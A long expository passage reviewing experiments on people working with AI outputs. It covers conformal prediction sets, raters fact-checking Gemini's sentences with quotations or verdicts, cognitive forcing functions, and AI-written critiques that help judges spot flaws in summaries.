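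Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018), in *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, measured how much selecting high scorers, by itself, improves accuracy. They gave 114 students a set of face tests and a version of the passport task with four candidates per list, then repeated the passport task a week later with new faces. The whole group averaged 70.5% the second time. Students whose earlier scores were at least one standard deviation above average scored 77.9%, mainly because they made fewer false matches. Earlier scores on the passport task predicted later performance better than any other single test, so an employer would do better to test applicants on the actual job than on a general face test.

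Pooling several people's judgments helped more. Balsdon and colleagues averaged the ratings of randomly chosen students who had worked separately, and measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance. Accuracy was 0.873 for individuals, 0.941 for groups of three and 0.963 for groups of three high scorers. Increasing the group size beyond eight improved accuracy very little.

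Averaging works when people make different mistakes, because those mistakes tend to cancel out. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, an area of 0.873 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.6. If errors were independent, averaging three people would multiply this by √3, to about 2.8. The actual area was 0.941, which corresponds to about 2.2, so the students must have found some of the same faces confusing. Adding more people cannot remove the errors they share, which may be why the gains stopped at about eight. Software may make different mistakes from people, and in evidence to Parliament, White and colleagues recommend combining the judgments of several people and algorithms.

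## People choosing a label from a set of AI predictions

The passport software returned eight faces for every applicant, whether the search was easy or hard. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in 2005, varies the length of the list with the difficulty of the case. The designer chooses how often the list should include the right answer, and the method makes the lists just long enough to meet that rate. Researchers call such a list a prediction set.

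### Building a set

The method starts from a classifier, a program that gives each possible label a probability. Suppose it sorts photographs of animals into five labels. The designer collects photographs that the classifier was not trained on and whose correct labels she knows. For each of these calibration examples, she calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, so a higher score means a worse prediction. She then chooses α, the share of prediction sets that may omit the correct label. With m calibration examples, she ranks the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as her threshold.

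With 19 examples and α = 0.1, she counts 20 × 0.9 = 18 places. Suppose the 18th smallest score is 0.85, which becomes the threshold. For a new photograph, she scores every label in the same way and keeps those that score 0.85 or less. With α = 0.2, she would count only 16 places, and the threshold might be 0.70.

| Label | Probability | Score | In the set at α = 0.1 | In the set at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
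| Dog | 50% | 0.50 | Yes | Yes |
| Wolf | 25% | 0.75 | Yes | No |
| Fox | 16% | 0.84 | Yes | No |
| Cat | 6% | 0.94 | No | No |
| Bear | 3% | 0.97 | No | No |

A sharp photograph that the classifier labels "dog" with 97% confidence would get a one-label set at both α = 0.1 and α = 0.2. A very blurred photograph, with each of the five labels at 20%, would get all five labels at α = 0.1 and an empty set at α = 0.2.

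The method works because, if the new photograph comes from the same source as the calibration examples, the score of its right label is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 scores. The score therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of landing in the first 18 places, which puts the right label in the set. This is true however bad the classifier is, but a bad classifier needs larger sets. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports that language models' sets grew as the required coverage rose, and that stronger models needed smaller sets for the same coverage.

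### Coverage against choice

If people must choose from the set, they can be right only when it contains the right label. Their accuracy is then

(1 − α) × s

where s is the chance that they pick the right label when it is there. The estimate for the passport search multiplied the same two factors, but here the designer can set the first one. Lowering α raises coverage, but it also lengthens the sets, which usually lowers s.

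Suppose that at α = 0.02 people pick the right label from 80% of the sets that contain it. Their accuracy is 0.98 × 0.80, or 78%. At α = 0.10 the sets are shorter, and if people now pick the right label from 92% of the sets that contain it, accuracy is 0.90 × 0.92, or 83%. The designer has given up 8 points of coverage and gained about 4 points of accuracy. Raising α much further would eventually lower accuracy, because at α = 0.30 it could not exceed 70% even if people always picked the right label when the set contained it.

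The best α depends on who is choosing. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extremes, an expert who always picks the right label if it is in the set and a guesser who picks at random. With 90% coverage and three labels in every set, the expert would be right 90% of the time and the guesser 30%. Since the expert's accuracy equals the coverage, she does best when shown every possible label, while the guesser does best when shown only the most likely one.

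Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, proposed making people choose a label from the set. They argued that people are bad at judging when to trust a classifier, and wouldn't have to make that judgment if they couldn't overrule it. They tested the idea on simulated people. A simulated person and a classifier that were each right half the time were right 68% of the time together. More accurate simulated people did best with longer sets.

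That result is probably too favourable. In the main simulations, a person's chance of a mistake depended on the correct label but not on the particular image, whereas real people and classifiers tend to struggle with the same images.

### Strict and lenient sets

In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) then tested real people, recruiting 2,751 participants online. The participants made 194,407 predictions about 1,200 photographs, each from one of 16 everyday categories, such as "oven", "bicycle" or "bear". The researchers had added enough visual noise that people sometimes misidentified the photographs. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time.

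In the strict version, participants could choose only from the set. In the lenient version, they could also choose "Other" and give a label from outside it. If the set was empty, both versions allowed any of the 16 labels. The researchers covered every set that the classifier could produce for each photograph to compare the two versions across the whole range of α. The strict version gave higher accuracy at every competitive setting. At high values of α, both versions had similar accuracy, close to that of people working unaided, because more sets were empty.

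This is surprising, since the strict version guarantees an error whenever the set omits the right label. It makes L in the break-even formula as large as possible, because people lose all the accuracy they would have had alone on those cases. If they would have got half of those cases right, L is 50 points. If the sets raise accuracy by 10 points on the other cases, they would need to include the right label at least 50/60 of the time, or 83%, to help overall.

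But the lenient version, which lets people choose a label outside the set, also has a drawback. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez counted how often participants using it chose the right label when the set lacked it, and how often they chose a wrong label when the set contained the right one. The wrong choices were consistently more common. Some of them must have been labels inside the set, which the strict version also permits, so the count doesn't show how often people went outside a set that contained the right label. The overall accuracies are better evidence that letting people choose outside the set caused more errors than it prevented.

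When coverage is high, a small increase in mistakes can cancel the benefit of letting people choose "Other". Suppose the sets contain the right label in 95% of cases. If people get 40% of the remaining cases right by choosing "Other", accuracy rises by 2 percentage points. Extra mistakes on just over 2% of the sets that contain the right label would cancel that gain.

The experiment tested ordinary people on pictures of ordinary objects, and the pictures contained everything they needed to know. A doctor who has examined the patient might find the right label far more often when the set leaves it out. The strict rule also needs a full list of possible labels that always includes the correct one, and a police search has no such list. Straitouri and colleagues compare their design to aircraft systems that stop pilots from taking certain actions, but add that an expert should still be able to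 switch the system off in extreme circumstances.

### Are smaller sets always easier?

To find the best α, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a person who picks the right label from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set that still contained it. They call this counterfactual monotonicity.

The experiment used 120 calibration photographs, so there are only 120 different settings of α to compare. Under the assumption, an algorithm can try the middle setting first and infer from the person's answer what would have happened at about half of the others. It needs about seven answers to get one result for every setting, compared with 120 if it tried each separately.

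No experiment can confirm the assumption directly, because nobody can see how the same person would have answered the same question at the same moment with a different set. But researchers can check whether smaller sets help on average. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez grouped the photographs by difficulty and the participants by skill, looking only at sets that contained the right label. People were more accurate with smaller sets except on very easy photographs, where they were almost always right anyway. The researchers also shuffled the recorded successes and failures between sets to break the pattern. Even when they did this for every photograph, one of their algorithms chose a setting whose accuracy was only 3.8% below the best available.

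Which labels are in the set matters, as well as how many. A conformal set adds labels in order of the classifier's confidence, but *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) shows that this order can be wrong for the person choosing. In the paper's example, label 1 is right with probability 0.40, label 2 with 0.35 and label 3 with 0.25. The person never confuses labels 2 and 3 with each other, but when either is right, she picks label 1 instead 40% of the time. When label 1 is right, she picks among all three at random.

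When she sees all three labels, she is right with probability 0.40 × ⅓ + 0.60 × 0.60, or 49%, and no other conformal set does better. When she sees only labels 2 and 3, she is right 60% of the time, because label 1 is no longer there to confuse her. Removing it lowers coverage from 100% to 60% but raises her accuracy by 11 points. Judging a system by average accuracy is dangerous, however, because if label 1 were a cancer, the two-label set would make her miss every case of it.

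De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every problem. Their shortcut builds each set one label at a time, using records of which labels people confuse. In a simulation with the same noisy photographs, the simulated person was right 77.1% of the time alone, and the classifier was right 85.7% of the time. The person's accuracy rose to 91.9% with the best conformal sets and 92.5% with the shortcut's sets, so tailoring the sets to people's confusions added little.

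### Sets against other kinds of help

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested sets without the strict rule, so people could choose any label. The 450 participants were randomly assigned to get either a conformal set, a list that always had three labels, or no help. Each did one of three tasks: naming an object photographed from an awkward angle and shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence from Wikipedia. Those who got help knew how often the sets included the right label, but saw no ranking or probabilities.

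The last two columns of the table give the effect on accuracy in standard deviations.

| Task | Classifier's accuracy | Coverage of conformal sets | Average labels per set | Conformal sets against no help | Conformal sets against three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

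People were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with three-label lists on every task, even though the lists contained the correct label slightly more often. On emotions, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated that task with longer conformal sets, averaging 2.77 labels, accuracy was 56.9%. The sets helped most when they contained a single label, so much of their advantage seems to come from cases where the classifier's confidence was high and people saw one label instead of three.

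People still often missed a right label in front of them. On emotions, the sets contained it in about 92% of cases and people chose from the set 92% of the time, but they were right only 59% of the time. So in roughly a quarter of cases, at the least, they picked a wrong label when the right one was also in the set. (Human annotators had decided which emotion was right, so some of these mistakes may be reasonable disagreements.)

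The classifier alone was more accurate than people who used its sets on emotions and names. On objects, people outperformed the classifier even without help, and its sets improved their performance further. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across many experiments.

The trial doesn't show whether a set is better than a single answer, which is simpler to display. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, with either no help, the classifier's top answer, its top ten answers or a conformal set. The single answers and the lists of ten came with the classifier's probabilities. People could search all 1,000 possible labels.

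On easy images, people did no better with conformal sets than with the other two displays, and sometimes worse. The sets had some advantage on images the researchers had corrupted with blur, snow or frost, especially when the sets were small. The classifier's top answer was much less reliable on these images, so the alternatives were more useful.

Set length may be part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues aimed for 95% coverage. In a test on 25,000 uncorrupted photographs, 56% of the sets had at most one label, but about 5% had more than 100. A person who can't identify an object gets little help from a list of 100 candidates. A bare set also gives less information than a ranked list with probabilities.

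### What a set leaves open

A person can't tell from a set which of its members is most likely, so there is no single right way to use it. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* with an example, adapted here to medicine. Suppose half the patients with a certain rash have eczema, a third have psoriasis and a sixth have melanoma. A system with 95% coverage gives a doctor a set containing psoriasis and melanoma.

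The doctor might keep the usual odds between psoriasis and melanoma and leave 5% for eczema, which makes psoriasis 63% likely and melanoma 32%. She might treat the two as equally likely. Or she might ignore the odds and refer the patient for melanoma to guard against the worst possibility. This last policy is optimal for limiting the worst outcome, but a doctor with few specialist appointments to give out may have other aims. With a reliable probability for each disease, she could weigh the risks directly.

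The difficulty grows if she knows something the classifier doesn't, such as how fast the rash has spread. The coverage was calculated without that knowledge, and she can't tell from the set or the 95% figure how to combine it with the prediction, yet such knowledge is a main reason to involve her. Hullman and colleagues point out that when a person has no information beyond the model's, we should expect automation to make the best decisions. The strict rule is therefore most attractive when she has nothing to add and is least needed. It could do the most damage when she knows something decisive that points to a label outside the set.

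People use these sets in different ways. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants recalled a label first and then checked whether it was in the set. Others read the set before looking closely at the image, which left them more exposed to anchoring on the AI's candidates.

The 95% is also an average across sets, and people easily misread it as the chance that a particular set contains the right answer. A method with 90% average coverage could, for example, cover 97.5% of the easier 80% of cases and only 60% of the rest. No method can guarantee the same coverage for every case without further assumptions about the data. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, the classifier was poor at recognising some objects, including bandages and batteries, and people who saw its sets tended to do worse on those objects than people without help.

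Even average coverage depends on the calibration examples. If the designer in the animal example happened to collect 19 unrepresentative photographs, her sets could be much too short. About one batch of 19 in twelve would give less than 80% coverage instead of the intended 90%, according to Straitouri and colleagues' formula for this variation. With 999 examples, coverage would usually be within 2 percentage points of the target. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the usual guarantee may encourage clinicians to rely on calibration sets that are too small, because it holds for sets of any size.

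New cases must also resemble the calibration examples, so a hospital that buys a different scanner may lose the guarantee without noticing. A very poor model can still have good coverage, because a set that lists every possible diagnosis always includes the right one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that conformal prediction raised one eye disease screening model's coverage from almost nothing to near the target, but cautions that reaching the target establishes neither clinical usefulness nor reliable predictions for individual patients.

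### Answers with no fixed list

A classifier scores a fixed list of labels, but a language model can answer a question in countless ways. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) uses a common workaround, which is to ask the model the same question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and treat each group as a label. The method then scores the groups and keeps the most reliable. If the new questions resemble the calibration questions, the groups it keeps will, with the chosen probability, include at least one acceptable answer.

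That assumes the model produced an acceptable answer. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the limit this imposes. Suppose a designer samples ten answers to each of 500 calibration questions, and all ten are wrong for 60 of the questions. Even a set containing every sampled answer would fail on about 12% of questions, so she can't promise coverage above 88%. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) calls this limit the "matchability ceiling". It can be low on hard questions. It was 59% for AMIE's lists of diagnoses, and no rule for choosing from those lists could have raised it.

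Researchers also have to define an acceptable answer. Requiring the exact wording would reject good paraphrases, so they use looser tests that compare meaning. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues that these tests may accept incomplete or misleading answers. A set could then meet its coverage target without containing an answer that a careful expert would accept.

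The strict rule is hard to defend for such questions. With 16 categories, a designer can lengthen the sets until they include every label, but no number of sampled answers is sure to include a right one. People therefore need a way to reject the whole set, though the photograph experiment suggests that they will sometimes reject sets that contain a right answer. How often they do this with a language model's answers probably depends on what evidence they have for checking those answers.

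## Raters fact-checking AI sentences with evidence or with verdicts

A second AI system can help a person check a language model's answer by finding web pages, picking out quotations, arguing for a conclusion or just giving a verdict. Jain and colleagues compared these kinds of help on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. In a typical example, the user had asked why some lakes are green, and the rater had to judge the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three people trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as the truth.

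The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human demonstrations. It split each sentence into factual claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied about each claim and gave an overall verdict. The verdict was right for 87.7% of the sentences. Online workers who could search the web but had no help from the AI were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence received an average of 5.5 ratings from these workers, and the majority rating was right for 80.6% of sentences. The AI was therefore more accurate than the workers, and in such cases human-AI combinations tend to do worse than the AI alone.

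### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

To measure the AI's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded runs with formatting errors. Confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the majority verdict. If 33 runs remained and 20 rated the sentence accurate, the verdict would be "accurate" with 61% confidence.

Jain and colleagues kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the majority rating from people. On the 280 sentences (15%) that went to people, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Judging from the overall figures, the AI was right about 92% of the time on the other 1,638 and people about 82%. Both were less accurate on the low-confidence sentences, the AI by about 32 points and people by about 11.

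Using people's ratings for the 280 sentences raised accuracy over the whole set by

(280/1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 1.6 percentage points

from 87.7% to 89.3%, a statistically significant gain. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which may flatter the result. But a range of thresholds below 74% also did better than the AI alone.

If people check only the sentences where an AI has low confidence, they can't catch the errors it makes with high confidence. The fact-checker made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were in sentences that were never sent to a person. Even perfect raters could therefore have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

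### Which help to show

The next experiment tested whether the AI could help people fact-check the sentences it was unsure about, even though people were more accurate than the AI on those sentences. Of ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, one worked unaided and the others saw different parts of the AI's output, with repeated warnings that it could be misleading. The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences for five of the groups.

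| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposing sets of reasoning and verdicts | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

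(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. One caption in the paper gives unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but the appendix gives 67.3%, which fits the split between right and wrong verdicts.)

Of the nine kinds of help tested, only search results with quotations made raters significantly more accurate than raters with no help (p = 0.023). This is modest evidence, because one result of that strength among nine comparisons could be luck. Quotations also did not significantly outperform most of the other displays. The harm from wrong verdicts is much better established (p < 0.001 when the verdicts came with evidence and reasoning).

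When raters saw the AI's reasoning with its verdicts, they did about 15 points better if the AI was right and about 16 points worse if it was wrong. By the break-even formula, this help improves results overall if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. It was right on 60.5% of these sentences, so the net gain was small. With quotations, raters did 8 points better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong.

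Signal detection theory makes the difference clearer if we count a rater as accepting the AI's verdict whenever she reached the same one, whether or not she saw it. Unaided raters then have a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.9 and a bias (c) of −0.1. With quotations, d′ rises to about 1.2 and c barely moves. With reasoning and verdicts, d′ is only about 1.0, but c falls to −0.6. Quotations seem to have made people better at telling accurate sentences from inaccurate ones, whereas verdicts mostly made them readier to agree with the AI.

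Wrong verdicts lowered raters' accuracy even when raters were told that the AI was unsure. The AI's confidence was 62% or less on all of these sentences, and the groups that saw this figure next to the verdict still did significantly worse than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong. A wrong verdict shown alone also seemed to lower accuracy, but that loss was not quite significant.

Search results without selected quotations made almost no difference, although raters spent longer on them than on any other display. The AI apparently helped by finding the few lines that mattered. However, every kind of help made raters slower than they were unaided.

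The opposing arguments resembled a one-round debate, with one set of reasoning for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". They did not mislead raters when the AI's own verdict was wrong, but they also did not help when it was right. Jain and colleagues had not trained the model to argue both sides, and the display contained twice as much text as the next longest, so raters may have ignored it. Other experiments have tested debate under more favorable conditions.

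The researchers also offered some groups a bonus, equal to their hourly pay, for reaching 80% accuracy. The bonus did not reduce the harm from wrong verdicts, so carelessness is probably not the main cause of that harm. Unaided raters were more accurate on sentences the AI got wrong when offered the bonus (67.1%, compared with 61.4% without it). When everyone was offered the bonus, the lead of raters shown quotations over unaided raters shrank to 3.5 points and was no longer significant.

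Jain and colleagues point out a limitation of their finding that quotations did no harm. They sorted the sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, but a wrong verdict can rest on sound evidence. The AI may have found the right quotation and misread it, so a rater who saw only the quotation had good evidence. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when the quotations are misleading. A program checked that each one appeared word for word in the search results, but an accurate quotation can still come from an unreliable page or leave out a sentence that contradicts it.

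### After practice

To combine quotations with routing, the researchers collected more ratings from 264 people who saw the search results and quotations. Individually, these people were right 75.1% of the time on the 280 sentences, and their majority rating was right 84.5% of the time. Using their ratings instead of the unaided ones raised accuracy over the whole set from 89.3% to 91.3%.

Part of that 2-point gain may come from practice, because people who had taken part before could join this experiment, whereas the 89.3% came from the first one. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%. Routing with their majority ratings gave 90.3% over the whole set, even with fewer ratings per sentence. Adding quotations gave 90.5%, no real improvement.

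For these more practised raters, the AI's full output began to reduce accuracy. Those who saw its quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence were right 70.0% of the time, about 4 percentage points less than those without help. This is to be expected, since when people do better alone, right verdicts have fewer of their mistakes to correct and wrong verdicts can mislead them on more of the sentences they would have judged correctly. However, the comparison over time is not randomised, so the people who came back may have been more skilled or keener than those who didn't.

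Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target" for this reason. Researchers behind this work have since left Google DeepMind to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit that plans to spend its first six months combining people and AI systems into better judges.

### Passages, explanations and whole documents

Raters in those experiments could search the whole web. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian science agency CSIRO, studied a narrower task in which a single document contained the answer. They asked 162 Americans to check details that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The AI's original answers were all correct, so the researchers told it to write plausible wrong ones too, which made up about 30% of the answers people checked.

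A third of the participants checked the answers against the full article. Another third saw the three passages that a standard keyword search ranked as the best matches for the answer. The rest saw an explanation from a language model.

| What people saw | Seconds per judgement | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 91% | 74% | 2.0 | −0.3 |
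| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 84% | 81% | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 98% | 40% | 1.8 | −1.2 |

The last four columns are estimates from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of answers were wrong. Irons and colleagues directly confirm the main point, that people given explanations caught significantly fewer errors than either of the other groups.

Neither overall accuracy nor people's confidence in their judgements differed significantly between the groups. Sensitivity was also about the same by these estimates. The explanations mainly changed the criterion, so people accepted almost all the right answers and most of the wrong ones. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong, the same rates would have given the explanation group the highest accuracy of the three, at 92%, though it would still have missed six in ten errors.

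The planted errors were fairly obvious, such as one that placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. But the explanations were unusually one-sided. The researchers told the language model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. The model sometimes contradicted a wrong answer anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations. Explanations from a model instructed to look for mistakes might do less harm.

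For simple answers, such as a location, the type of help made no difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people given the full article were significantly more accurate than those given explanations, and people given three passages were in between. The passage group also rejected more answers, perhaps because the passages did not always contain everything they needed.

### Convincing but wrong

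In an earlier experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 online workers judged claims that other people had written to be hard to check. The explanations, which were not deliberately one-sided, came from GPT-3.5, which used ten paragraphs from Wikipedia to classify each claim as true or false. It was right 78% of the time. Each kind of help in the table had only 16 participants, who judged 20 claims each.

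| What people saw | GPT-3.5's verdict right | GPT-3.5's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Opposing explanations | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with explanations, 73% with the paragraphs, and 59% with the claim alone. They took about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half minutes with the paragraphs. A company that measured only speed and overall accuracy would choose the explanations, even though people who read them did worse than chance on the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong.

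People took as long with both the paragraphs and the explanation as with the paragraphs alone, and they were no more accurate overall. When people overcame a wrong explanation without seeing the paragraphs, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. They would not have that clue if a wrong explanation were consistent.

The opposing explanations show why arguments are a poor substitute for evidence. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers by wins. GPT-3.5 generated an argument for the claim that ranked him third and an argument against it that ranked him fifth. Both gave his total as 2,326 wins and named Wikipedia as the source. Without the paragraphs, a reader who didn't know baseball could only guess which was right.

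### When a verdict is the better help

People did better with verdicts and explanations than with evidence when the AI was right, and worse when it was wrong. The break-even formula therefore gives the share of correct AI answers above which people would do better with a verdict than with evidence. In the table, "verdict" means the display with reasoning and a verdict, or an explanation that takes a side, and "evidence" means quotations or passages.

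| Study | Verdict's lead when the AI was right | Evidence's lead when the AI was wrong | Break-even share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 7 points | 19 points | 74% | 60.5% |
| Irons and colleagues | 14 points | 40 points | 74% | 70% |
| Si and colleagues | 8 points | 19 points | 70% | 78% |

The break-even shares are close together, but this is partly luck, because the underlying averages are so uncertain. The shares help explain why evidence may help people more than a verdict on the difficult cases that an AI passes to them, even where a verdict would help more across all cases.

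When the AI is accurate enough that its verdicts help people more than evidence does, there may be little reason to ask a person. At the rates Jain and colleagues found, people with quotations would be right about 75% of the time if the AI were right 74% of the time, so the AI alone would do about as well. The same is true in the study by Si and colleagues. The CSIRO study is an exception because the article settled the matter, and people at the break-even point would still be right about 83% of the time.

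### Something to judge or an answer to adopt

Jain and colleagues suggest that quotations without a conclusion make people analyse the material, because they have to reach a verdict themselves instead of adopting one they are given. Irons and colleagues draw a similar distinction from older research on automation, in which machines that gather information tend to help people, while those that also recommend a decision make people worse at noticing errors.

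The effort of checking may also matter. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on how people respond to AI errors, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) argue that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. This account is plausible and fits the shifts in criterion, but Blanchard and colleagues note that most studies measure whether people relied on an answer, not whether they checked it.

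Explanations do not always make fact-checking worse. *Show me the evidence* (Warren and colleagues, 2026) varied the explanations that accompanied an AI's fact-checking predictions. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this study, explanations did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation, and people often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. People who said they relied less on the AI used the evidence more. These results fit the other results if much of the harm comes from the verdict. In *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2024), wrong labels from a language model also misled online workers, though the workers were less confident when they made these mistakes.

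### When rejecting an answer takes work

A verdict is also easier to accept if rejecting it means more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,784 people who checked greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each person saw ten emissions tables, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked the value correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the values themselves. Half of the participants also had to type in the right value whenever they marked one incorrect.

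People who had to supply the right value rejected fewer of the AI's values, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was no lower, and in the simple comparison it was slightly higher (68% against 66%). The extra work apparently made them want more evidence before they rejected a value. Requiring corrections would be a poor choice in a job where a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group mark the errors and another correct them, so that nobody can save effort by accepting the AI's value.

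People caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules, such as what a figure must cover to count. Neither a bonus for the most accurate participants nor a run of three right or three wrong values at the start made a meaningful difference.

Among the 1,230 participants who had completed a survey about AI a week earlier, those with more favourable views of AI missed more errors and were less accurate. The survey can't show that their attitudes caused the difference. Everyone in the experiment worked with the AI's values, so the experiment doesn't show whether those values helped people overall.

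### Making people answer first

Designers who want to keep the verdict can try to make people think before they adopt it. Psychologists call such interventions cognitive forcing functions, and medicine has long used them in the form of checklists and diagnostic "time-outs". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 online workers. One made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, then let them change their answer. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

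Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table shows how often participants identified it.

| Condition | All meals | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | about 40% | 49% |
| Suggestion with explanation | 56% | about 72% | 8% |
| Suggestion with a forcing function | 57% | about 67% | 27% |

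The figures for "AI right" are estimates from the other two columns. When the AI was wrong, people with an ordinary explanation were right only 8% of the time, 41 percentage points less than people working alone. Forcing functions recovered 19 of those points. But people using them also seem to have ignored more good suggestions, so overall accuracy hardly changed. By these estimates, forcing functions raise accuracy compared with a plain suggestion only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time.

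These averages pool all three forcing functions, which did not differ significantly from one another, so the study doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. Jain and colleagues' raters who were given quotations also had to form their own answer, but they had no AI verdict to compare it with afterwards, so they couldn't adopt a wrong verdict or benefit from a right one.

People view a system less favorably when it forces them to think. Participants rated the designs with forcing functions as more complex than the ordinary explanations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, also warns that too much disruption can add mental effort and reduce both performance and trust. In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, the more people liked and trusted a system, the worse they did when it was wrong. A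 company that picks the design users prefer could easily end up with the one that lets the most errors through.

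## Judges shown AI critiques and debates

An AI can also help someone judge an answer by pointing out a particular mistake in it. The claimed mistake is then the candidate she accepts or rejects. This suits recognition well, because a mistake is often easier to check than to find. To find a bug in a program, she may have to read all of it and work out how each part could fail. If the AI tells her that the function for hexadecimal numbers uses base 8 instead of base 16, she only has to look at one line to check.

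A valid criticism shows that an answer is wrong, but an answer that receives no criticism may still be wrong. Suppose half of a batch of programs contain a serious bug, and an AI critic finds the bug in 70% of those and never reports a false one. When the critic reports nothing, the chance that the program is faulty falls only from 50% to 23% (15 of every 65 programs with no reported bug). A critique also doesn't show which flaws the critic missed. The breast-screening readers had the same problem when they overlooked cancers that the AI had failed to mark.

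### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained a language model to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. Paid labellers then listed every flaw they could find in a set of summaries. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could copy, edit or ignore.

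The writers of some summaries had planted a flaw that was hard to spot. Labellers found it 45% of the time with the AI's critiques and 27% of the time without them. This result is more convincing than a count of reported flaws, because labellers would raise that count just by accepting every flaw the AI suggested, real or not.

The same writers judged whether the labellers' other criticisms of these summaries were valid. They approved 71% of the criticisms from labellers with help and 73% of those from labellers without it. Labellers with help wrote more criticisms, so by these figures valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39.

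Across all the summaries, labellers with AI help reported about 50% more flaws than unaided labellers. They took about as many flaws from the AI as unaided labellers found, so they must have added only about half as many of their own. Some of that drop is harmless, since they didn't need to write down flaws the AI had already listed, but they may also have searched less.

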